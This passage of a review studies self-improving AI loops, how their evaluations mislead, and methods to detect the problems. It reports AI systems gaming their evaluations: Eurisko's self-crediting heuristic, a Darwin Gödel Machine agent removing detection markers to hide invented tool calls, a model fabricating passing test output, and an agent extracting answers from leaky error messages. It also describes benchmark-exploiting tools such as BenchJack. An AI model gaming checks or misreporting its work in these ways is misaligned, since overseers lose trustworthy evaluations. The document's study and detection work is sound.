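| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 500 | 82.0% | 65.6% |

Qu and colleagues report only one run for each row of their results. They tried every item three times, but that measures the final agent more precisely without showing how much results vary between runs. On AIME, the gain is 54 correct answers out of 90 (60.0%) instead of 48, which could plausibly be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is five more tasks. Two other runs without benchmark feedback scored higher on AIME, at 70.0% and 66.7%, though one was meant to improve tool use and the other factual knowledge.

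The fall on SimpleQA is far too large to be noise in the test, though another run might not repeat it. Proxy exploitation doesn't explain it, since the proxy score itself fell. The controller in *RSI-Env* accepts any new version that loads and runs, whatever its score, so nothing in the loop stops a decline.

The run aimed at factual knowledge had no access to SimpleQA, and its score on that test rose from 82.0% to 88.0%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Someone who measured only factual knowledge would have missed this drop and called the run a success.

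### Luck in choosing the best candidate

A version can also score too high by chance, without exploiting anything. Suppose a loop tries 50 candidates that all have a true score of 70, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, roughly what 500 pass-or-fail tasks give. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look about 4.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 candidates, it would look about 6.5 points better.

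A whole history of progress can arise this way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a loop in which no proposal is ever better than the starting system. The loop accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far, and the errors in the scores are independent. Each new score has a chance of 1/i of being the highest of the first i, counting the starting score, so out of N proposals the loop accepts on average

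1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If a loop keeps any proposal that scores higher than the best so far, then given 99 useless proposals it would accept about four and report a gain of about 2.5 standard errors. An unbiased outside check would show an average gain of zero. Real loops usually test all candidates on the same tasks, so the errors in their scores tend to be correlated and the false gain is often smaller. Running the loop with shuffled scores directly estimates the false gain.

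Fresh tasks of the same kind help to separate luck from exploitation. A lucky candidate falls back to 70 on them. A candidate that exploits a flaw shared by all such tasks keeps its high score, just as the ticking function would pass any number of new lists without repeats. Only a test of what the tasks leave out, such as lists with repeats, will expose the exploit. Memorised answers, such as the compiler's lookup table, also fail on fresh tasks, so someone has to read the code to tell whether a fall in score came from luck or memorisation.

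### Rules for accepting a change

A loop can avoid many false gains by requiring stronger evidence before a candidate replaces the current version. A simple rule is to accept only a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the candidate were no better. This works for one candidate, but with 50 independent tests of candidates that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the 5% among the tests, so that each of the 50 candidates has to pass at 0.1%.

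The correction still assumes that nobody used the evaluation tasks to write the candidates. A self-improving system breaks this assumption when it learns from its scores and is then tested on the same tasks. Its later candidates may be designed to suit those tasks.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE for this situation. The improver can use separate development data freely, but it never receives a score from the evaluation set. Its only feedback from that set is which candidate, if any, the loop promoted.

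For pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE ignores those that both the candidate and the current version pass, or that both fail. Suppose M tasks remain and the candidate passes w of them. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half, so the probability of w or more wins would be no higher than that of w or more heads in M coin tosses. The candidate passes if this probability is small enough. The total allowance for errors in one comparison is

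δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p + 1)].

Here α is the acceptable chance of any error in the whole run, t is the current round, p is the number of promotions so far and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion.

The formula counts possible histories. Each earlier promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so p promotions allow C(t − 1, p) · K^p histories. The improver learns nothing from the evaluation set except this history, so for any given history it would have written the same candidates whatever tasks the set contained. This makes an ordinary test valid for that history. REUSE divides the acceptable error among all possible histories, which keeps the total error within the acceptable level whichever history occurs.

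With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.16% in the first round. Suppose half of that goes to the test and half to estimating the size of the gain. A candidate whose results differ from the current version's on 20 tasks must then win 18 of them, while an ordinary 5% test would require 15. By round 100, after three promotions, a candidate would need at least 53 wins, even with no losses.

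Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each, and they did 30 runs per rule. They called a promotion false if it brought no gain on 50,000 examples that the loop never used. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the results were:

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain on unused examples |
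|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided evenly among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

About 19% of the promotions under the simplest rule were false, yet its final program was as good as the one from REUSE. The false promotions evidently did little harm here, since the loop also found large real gains. REUSE adds a record of improvements that someone can trust. Dividing the 5% evenly was too strict for such a small evaluation set, probably because it required much more evidence than REUSE in the early rounds, when large gains are available. With 10,000 examples, the even division gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19.

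The even division doesn't correct for candidates that adapt to the evaluation set, but it also made no false promotions at either size, so the experiment doesn't show that this correction was necessary. The experiment used one dataset and a weak proposer, and a stronger agent might adapt much more.

Under its assumptions, REUSE guarantees with 95% probability that every promotion is a real gain on tasks from the same source, scored in the same way. It doesn't protect against what the tests leave out, so given enough test lists without repeats, it would promote the ticking function with high confidence.

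### Checks that share the evaluator's bias

Fresh tasks also fail to help if the same kind of judge scores them. Suppose the loop uses a language model as judge, the judge favours long answers, and the answers grow longer during the run. Let b be the number of points that this bias adds to a system's score. Let λ be the share of the bias that also affects the outside check, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The second proposition of Chen, Zhu and Zheng is that the check will on average overstate the true gain by

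λ × (average rise in b over the run).

If the loop's judge scores longer answers 6 points too high and the outside judge has half that bias, checking with the outside judge overstates the gain by 3 points, no matter how many new tasks the check uses.

Choosing a judge from another company may not make λ zero. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while their accuracy stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the wrong answers too. Estimating λ requires a reference without this bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a fixed set with known labels.

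### Whether the improver itself has improved

All these checks concern the product, such as a kernel or a coding agent. Many researchers also claim that their system has become better at making improvements. Rising scores can't establish this, because the improver and the thing it improves usually change together.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If a run uses an early improver on A and a later one on B, the later improver looks far better, although the two are equally good. Conversely, a better improver can gain less near the end of a run because little is left to improve. Their third proposition generalises the example. If the system's state determines which improver works on it, no number of ordinary runs can rule out that the improver makes no difference.

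A swap test avoids the problem by giving an earlier and a later improver identical copies of one starting system and the same budget, then using an outside check to compare what they produce. In an experiment with a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system and the updated improver added 7.2. The same design could measure recognition by giving both improvers the same program and the same incomplete tests, then comparing which omissions they report.

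Some researchers instead compare a normal run with one in which the improver stays fixed, as in the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent. This shows whether letting the improver change helps. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show which improver would do better on the same system.

Few studies take all these precautions. In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies that ran and evaluated a self-improvement loop, 90 of which call their own system recursive self-improvement. Of those 90:

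- 54 (60%) tested the result on tasks that had played no part in choosing versions or settings;
- 10 (11%) reported both the loop's own scores and an outside check for the same rounds;
- 20 (22%) reran the whole loop and applied an outside check to at least two of the runs;
- 33 (37%) compared the result with another method on the same budget.

Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, and results were mixed in the fourth. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the studies of physical systems it reviewed had yet isolated a gain due to recursion.

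The census counts only what studies report, so researchers may have done some of the missing checks without reporting them. An AI assistant also did the first reading of each paper and was often too generous. A person independently read a random sample, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, agreeing with the person in 174 of them. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in that sample, only 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% checked two or more reruns. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 60% figure is too high.

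## How self-modifying agents have exploited their scores

Zhao and colleagues measured exploitation rates in agents that improved code separate from their own. A self-modifying agent can rewrite its own code, which sometimes gives it access to the records that determine its score. Douglas Lenat encountered this problem more than forty years ago.

### Eurisko

Lenat's program Eurisko searched for interesting concepts and conjectures in several fields, including mathematics and the design of fleets for a war game. It chose what to try next using rules of thumb called heuristics. Heuristics could also edit other heuristics, so Eurisko could invent new ones. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when the program credited it with a valuable discovery.

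Lenat reported in the early 1980s that one of the first heuristics Eurisko invented soon reached almost the highest possible worth. He couldn't see what was so good about it, so he watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

Eurisko rated a heuristic by the discoveries that listed its name, without checking whether it had contributed to them. Lenat found it hard to stop heuristics from exploiting this, because they had access to Eurisko's code and could also have changed any safeguard he added. In the end he blocked them from changing a small part of the program.

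### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, which is almost never possible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system rewrites a coding agent's harness, but not the underlying language model, and measures the result on a benchmark.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. This starting agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, which can only replace a whole file at a time. Each iteration then has four steps:

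1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to how many working children it already has. By that rule, an agent that scores 40% and has four children is about half as likely to be picked as one that scores 20% and has one child.
2. A language model reads logs of the parent's benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
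3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Testing is expensive, so most agents attempt only some of the tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, a new agent attempts 10 tasks first and then 50 more if it passes that stage. It goes on to 200 only if it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, agents attempt at most 50 tasks during the run.

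The agent can change its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the archive or the rule for picking parents. One run of 80 iterations on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### How far its gains carried over

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task, then used a language model to choose among them. These features are sensible for any coding agent, and they also helped outside the conditions of the run.

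| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, as used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

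On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the run but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some of the difference is probably luck, because the agent was chosen as the best of many. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the rest must have been below 16.5 points.

The two tests with other models show that the new harness doesn't depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during its development. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new tasks, because they reuse the benchmark used to select the harness.

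Testing an agent on a benchmark it did not evolve on is a better outside check. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. An agent that had only found a flaw in SWE-bench would not be expected to double its score on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system acquires general skill. That seems right for most of what it learned on SWE-bench, but is less clear for what it learned on Polyglot.

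### The case of the missing markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its results as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it invented the output of six passing tests and said they confirmed its repair.

To detect this, the researchers had the harness write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Invented tool calls imitate real ones, so they tend to contain the markers too. The evaluator searched the model's own text for markers and treated any it found as a sign of an invented call.

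Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for having no invented calls and, if there were none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

After 150 iterations, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output if the tool had not run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because its harness no longer wrote the markers that the evaluator looked for, although the instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the evaluator would not detect them.

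Zhang and colleagues traced the perfect score to this edit, which the archive had recorded. They had already hidden the functions that searched for markers, because agents exploited the score more often when they could read that code. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent. As in Eurisko, the system could edit the records that the score depended on, which limits the value of protecting the evaluator.

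The archive kept both agents, so the honest solution was not lost, but anyone who took the highest scorer at the end would have chosen agent 114.

### A good agent can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. Its SWE-bench run gives some reason to doubt this, because two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

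*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper from ICLR 2026, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a high-scoring agent may produce weak descendants, while an apparently less capable agent may produce better ones.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a potential parent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Let s be the number of benchmark attempts that the clade has passed and f the number it has failed. When the system needs a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

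Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f)),

and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws average (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), which is close to the clade's pass rate, and a larger κ makes them vary less. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it still has some chance of being picked.

For example, suppose that agent A has solved 30 of 50 tasks and its two children have solved 10 each. Agent B has solved 20 of the 50, but its two children have solved 30 each. A has the higher score, but its clade has passed 50 of 150 attempts, while B's has passed 80. The draws for A and B average about 34% and 53%, so the system will usually develop B further.

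This mismatch can arise without any exploitation. The people running such a loop want, among other things, agents with potential for later improvement, and an agent's own score doesn't measure that potential. The clade measure partly corrects this omission, but it consists of scores on the same benchmark. If a whole line of agents exploited one lax test, they would raise s for all their ancestors, and the system would favour that line even more.

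### Later systems

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade rule but drew on more evidence for each self-modification. The earlier systems base an edit on one agent's run at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's runs on different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring fault from an accident, or compare a failed run with another agent's attempt at the same task.

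Both systems had the same starting agent, language model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and budget of 200 evaluations. Each evolved an agent on about 60 Polyglot tasks, and the researchers then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used in the run | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
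| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel agent gained 27 points on Polyglot and almost nothing elsewhere. Its fall on SWE-bench Pro could be chance, since it would be only two tasks in a set of 60. There is no sign that the Polyglot gain carried over, but the agent may simply have specialised in short exercises, so its results don't establish exploitation. The Mendel Gödel agent improved on all three benchmarks, gaining 42 points on Polyglot and 10 and 13 on the other two.

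Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent repetitions, so the two systems might rank differently in another run. They also tried their SWE-bench agents with two DeepSeek models and again found gains over the starting agent, but they tested on the same 60 tasks they had used to select the agents. Comparing runs in more detail can help explain why an agent fails a task, but it can't reveal a requirement that no task tests.

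*Hyperagents* (2026) lets a system change more of its own improvement process than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the improver, a fixed procedure that turns benchmark logs into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* puts the improver and the agent that does the tasks in one editable program. The experiments compare this system with a version whose improver stays fixed and with the original Darwin Gödel Machine. These comparisons alone wouldn't detect exploitation, because an improver that found a flaw in the benchmark could also raise the scores.

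Learning from sound evidence also matters more when an agent can modify the process that improves it. Roesner and Kohno (2026) imply in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that agents that learn from benchmark logs can carry a benchmark's flaws into their later work, so the people running them need to check the benchmark as carefully as the agent.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) returned to something like Lenat's solution. The same frozen model runs the harness, an evolver that rewrites the harness, and a meta-evolver that rewrites the evolver's strategy. The system cannot reach the code that runs the meta-evolver, the evaluation signals, or the division of tasks into visible and hidden ones. In four text-based game environments, the evolved harnesses improved on the starting harness by 15 to 39 percentage points. They brought no improvement in a fifth, the difficult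 dungeon game NetHack, and Zhou attributes this to the limits of the underlying model.

Such boundaries stop an agent from editing its evaluator, but they don't guarantee real progress. Zhou cites research in which evolved harnesses overfitted badly and sometimes did no better than the original agent given more attempts. Pu and colleagues cite another study, in which the scores used to accept or reject changes rose while an external measure of correctness fell.

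### Agents that build other agents

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of attempted exploitation among these systems. A coding agent had 12 or 24 hours to build a second agent for one of five kinds of task: competition mathematics, science questions, competitive programming, software repair or command-line work. The first agent was not strictly self-modifying, because it improved the second agent and not itself, but it worked in the same kind of loop, writing a version, getting a score and revising.

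The scores came from development tasks that the agent could use as often as time allowed. The final test was an outside check. It used different tasks, which the agent could not see, and the agent could not start the test itself. For science, the development set had 591 questions from one examination and the final test had 198 from another. The researchers kept the answers to both sets in a separate container.

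There were 39 combinations of a model and a kind of task, with three runs each. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then examined the code and records of every run for cheating, such as stored answers or attempts to reach a forbidden model. It flagged five of the 117 runs, or about 4%. According to Lu and colleagues, none of the five had an inflated final score.

At least three of the five cheating runs came from GPT-5.3-Codex. Those three scored 1.7%, 6.0% and 13.5% on their final tests, each the lowest of the model's three runs on that task. Three runs are too few to establish that cheating made the product worse, but trying to get round an evaluator does take time away from the task.

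Lu and colleagues describe in detail one case from when they were developing the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex discovered that the evaluation service's error messages revealed too much information, and used them to collect the questions and correct answers for all 591 development items in the science task. The answers did not help on the final test, which had different questions.

They also tried to provoke cheating. When they directly told models to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, the models almost always refused. So the researchers instead withheld the key that the agent's product needed to access a language model, and asked for a good score as usual. Seven of eight such trials ended in clear violations. In the eighth, the agent built a legitimate product without the key.

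Lu and colleagues attribute the cheating to strong optimisation pressure. But comparing seven in eight with five in 117 doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because the missing key also removed the normal way to succeed honestly. The trials do suggest that an agent is much more likely to cheat when it has no obvious honest way to succeed, and that its refusal of a direct request to cheat is a poor predictor of whether it will cheat in that situation.

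The 4% figure could be too low. The auditing model agreed with a human on all eight provoked trials, but seven of those were clear violations, so the agreement is little evidence of how well it finds a subtle violation among many clean runs. The auditing model was also one of the models being tested. The figure also covers much less than the rates Zhao and colleagues found, because the audit counted only broken rules.

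Most agents also failed at the intended task. Only five of the 39 combinations beat the average of the human-designed agents, and in a third of the 39 the standard deviation between runs was more than 10 percentage points. Agents in the better runs tended to leave more time between evaluations, while the number of evaluations hardly predicted the final score. This doesn't show that limiting access to the score would help, because an agent that thinks longer before each test may simply be better at design.

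### Whether the systems recognised what they exploited

| System | What it could change | What the score measured | What the score omitted | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its heuristics | Value of the discoveries that listed a heuristic | Whether the heuristic had contributed | A heuristic added its name to other discoveries | Lenat, by watching it work |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, tool-use experiment | Its harness, including the log | Markers in the model's text, then tool use | Invented tool calls without markers | An agent stopped writing the markers | Zhang and colleagues, who traced it to a code change |
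| Huxley-Gödel Machine, evolved on Polyglot | Its harness | Polyglot tasks solved | Performance on other programming work | A large gain did not carry over; no exploitation shown | Liu and colleagues, by using other benchmarks |
| Meta-Agent Challenge, science task | The agent it was building | Correct answers to development questions | Performance on new questions | An agent collected the development answers | An auditing model that read the records |

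In all three cases of exploitation, someone or something outside the system identified the problem. The systems' own actions are weaker evidence that they recognised it, and some of those actions required more understanding than others.

Eurisko's heuristic required none. Eurisko could have found the trick by trial and error, as GenProg did with the empty list.

The missing markers are harder to interpret, because a language model wrote the edit. It may have guessed that something searched for the markers, especially since the instructions told it to leave them alone, but the search functions were hidden. The comments in its code describe the change as a move to a structured log format, which is an ordinary change for a programmer to make. The comments might conceal the real reason, or the model might have tidied the log and forgotten the instruction, and the code and perfect score would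 be the same in either case.

Chance is a much less plausible explanation for how the agent got the leaked science answers. It had to find the weakness and use it repeatedly to get all 591 items, so it must in some sense have represented the error messages as a source of answers. This does not show that it recognised an omission, because it could have extracted the answers without taking into account that a score based on them would no longer measure skill at new questions. It might even have collected them as examples to learn from, though the rules did not allow it to get them this way.

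The same difficulty arises with one of the honest products, the best software-repair agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Claude Opus 4.7 built this agent and gave it a rule against editing test files. Agents that repair software sometimes change the tests instead of fixing the fault, so Opus 4.7 may have added the rule because it understood that passing altered tests is not the same as repairing the program. But it could also have added it because edits to test files wasted time and earned no points. The agent solved 65.2% of the final tasks, which doesn't show which reason Opus 4.7 had.

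The 112 runs that the auditing model did not flag are no easier to interpret than the flagged ones, because some of those agents may have noticed a weakness in the evaluation and not exploited it, while others may never have looked for one.

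## Testing whether a system recognises an omission

Records of ordinary runs rarely show whether an agent noticed an omission, so a tester can give the agent a mix of sound evaluations and evaluations with omissions the tester already knows about.

### Planting omissions in half of the evaluations

The tester starts with 80 programming tasks, each with a written goal and tests that cover it. The tester picks 40 at random and removes the tests for one requirement from each. For the sorting function, that could mean deleting every test list that contains a repeated number. The tester leaves the other 40 tasks unchanged. Every generation of the system then works on all 80.

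The system first does each task without a hint. The tester instructs it to put the written goal before the tests and gives it a place for comments, because a system with nowhere to report a defect may not report it. After the system submits its solution, the tester asks whether the goal requires anything that the tests don't check. Asking this earlier would give the system a hint.

The comments show what the system reports unprompted, and the answers show what it can name when asked. To see whether the system changed its search, the tester runs its solutions on the deleted tests. Suppose 95% of solutions meet the requirement in question when one copy of the system gets the full tests, but only 60% do when another copy gets the reduced tests. The 35-point difference shows how much the system relies on the tests for requirements already in the goal. A system that corrected for omissions would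 do about equally well with either set of tests.

A comment counts as a hit only if it names the requirement that the tester left untested. A claim that a sound evaluation misses some particular requirement counts as a false alarm. Without the sound half of the evaluations, a system could score well by listing every complaint it could think of.

The evaluations that the tester considers sound may still be flawed. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it audited. Before counting a false alarm, a person should check whether the system has found a real omission that the tester overlooked. If it has, the tester can drop that evaluation for every generation of the system.

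Each generation should also face some new kinds of omission, since it may have learned the old ones from its predecessors' records. The loop must not use the results to choose versions, or the test would become part of the proxy.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant flaws in test environments in such a way that they can detect when a system exploits one, without searching transcripts afterwards. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users wouldn't want. Both studies measure whether a system exploits a flaw, but measuring recognition also requires counting correct reports and false alarms.

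### An example with 40 flawed and 40 sound evaluations

Suppose an early and a later generation of the same system make these unprompted comments:

| Generation | Flawed evaluations flagged (of 40) | Sound evaluations flagged (of 40) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 | 4 | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Later | 20 | 14 | 50% | 35% | 0.39 |

Someone who counted only hits would conclude that recognition had improved. But false alarms rose even faster, and the discrimination index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") fell by about half. Psychologists use this index to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The formula is

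d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and lower rates give negative numbers. For the early generation, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.76. For the later one, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.35) is −0.39, so d′ is 0.39.

The formula assumes that every evaluation arouses some suspicion, and that the system comments when its suspicion passes a threshold. On average, flawed evaluations arouse d′ standard deviations more suspicion than sound ones. The later generation has a much lower threshold but is worse at telling the two kinds apart. It found 20 of the omissions and raised 14 false alarms. If the early generation had lowered its threshold until it raised the same number of false alarms, it would have found about 26.

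False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, because fewer than half of the evaluations in a real loop may have a flaw that matters. If 100 out of 1,000 did, the early generation would raise 30 correct alarms and 90 false ones. The later generation would raise 50 correct alarms and 315 false ones, and a person who had to check them all might soon start ignoring them.

However, 80 evaluations are too few to establish that discrimination fell. The standard error of d′ is about 0.34 for the early generation and 0.28 for the later one, so the fall of 0.37 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.44. At these rates, the tester would need about 230 evaluations of each kind for the fall to reach two standard errors. Giving both generations the same evaluations may reduce that number, because some omissions are harder for any system to spot.

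A system that raises no false alarms causes a different problem, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

The tester should calculate d′ separately for the unprompted comments and for the answers to the question. If it is near 0 for the comments and 1.5 for the answers, the system can tell flawed evaluations from sound ones when asked but doesn't do so unprompted.

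### Spotting exploitation in transcripts

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) measured both hits and false alarms on a related task, in which a model reads a transcript of another model's work and judges whether the other model exploited its evaluation. They combined eleven public datasets of such behaviour, gave six models up to 5,021 examples, and asked for the probability that each example was exploitation.

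| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (4,602 examples) | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example, so guessing gives 0.5. Like d′, it doesn't depend on a threshold. If the suspicion ratings for exploits and clean examples each follow a normal curve, an AUROC of 0.962 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5, and 0.817 to about 1.3. The two generations in the invented example would have AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.61.

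Like the later generation, GPT-5 Nano classified more than a third of the clean examples as exploitation. It correctly judged about 90% of the examples involving deception, about as many as the best models. Someone who tested it only on those examples might not notice that it flags far too many clean ones.

Among the models that judged every source, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools, which are the kind of record a self-modifying agent leaves behind. Most of this loss came from missed exploits, as the models' hit rates fell by 25 to 28 points. Tool use may not be the cause, because these transcripts also differ from the others in length, subject and how people labelled them.

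Many of these transcripts come from TRACE, which Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. TRACE is close to the half-planted design. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to make the exploits subtle, wrote transcripts of coding sessions, and three software engineers checked them. The final set has 268 transcripts with an exploit and 249 without.

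GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, which averages how well the model identifies exploits and how well it identifies clean transcripts, rather than a hit rate. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on a set split this evenly, so GPT-5.2's judgements of single transcripts look no better than chance. The cheaper models in *RH-Detect* judged most of their tool-use transcripts correctly, so the wording of the question probably accounts for some of the difference.

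Deshpande and colleagues found that exploits became easier to detect as the share of clean transcripts in a group increased. An auditor of a self-improvement loop could apply this by showing the judge several attempts at the same task side by side.

Obvious exploits are easier to detect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that tests hidden from the agent added little. In 2025, however, a simple METR monitor based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised so many false alarms that people had to review every run it flagged. On one set of runs, METR also inspected unusually high scores, and each method caught exploits that the other missed.

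In all these studies, the transcript already contains the exploit, and the judge only has to recognise it. High scores on transcripts therefore don't show that a model could find omissions in a test suite by itself.

### Auditing a benchmark when told to look

Models can find some kinds of gap very well when told what kind to look for. In April 2026, Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent had exposed gaps in eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

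The team's paper the following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws and build a working exploit. Across ten benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and reached at least 90% on all but AgentBench, which combines very different kinds of task.

A working exploit is good evidence of a hit, because anyone can run it and see the score. But not all 219 flaws have one. Wang and colleagues note that some can't be exploited on their own, and most affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. Since BenchJack exploited all ten benchmarks, the audit included no sound benchmark on which it could have raised a false alarm, so its results can't be used to calculate d′.

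BenchJack also had a lot of help from its designers, who gave it a list of eight types of flaw, drawn from past cases, and programs that search the code for some of them. These flaws are mainly ways to get points without doing the task. An agent good at finding them might still overlook a missing requirement, such as one about repeated numbers, which an honest agent could fail to meet without gaining anything.

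In a later experiment, a second agent repaired the benchmarks after reading about each flaw and exploit. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The second agent had blocked the exploits it read about without removing their cause, which was often that the agent being tested shared an environment with the evaluator.

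Three rounds of auditing and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks on those four benchmarks to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but an agent that searched differently might still find one.

### Finding loopholes and flagging one's own

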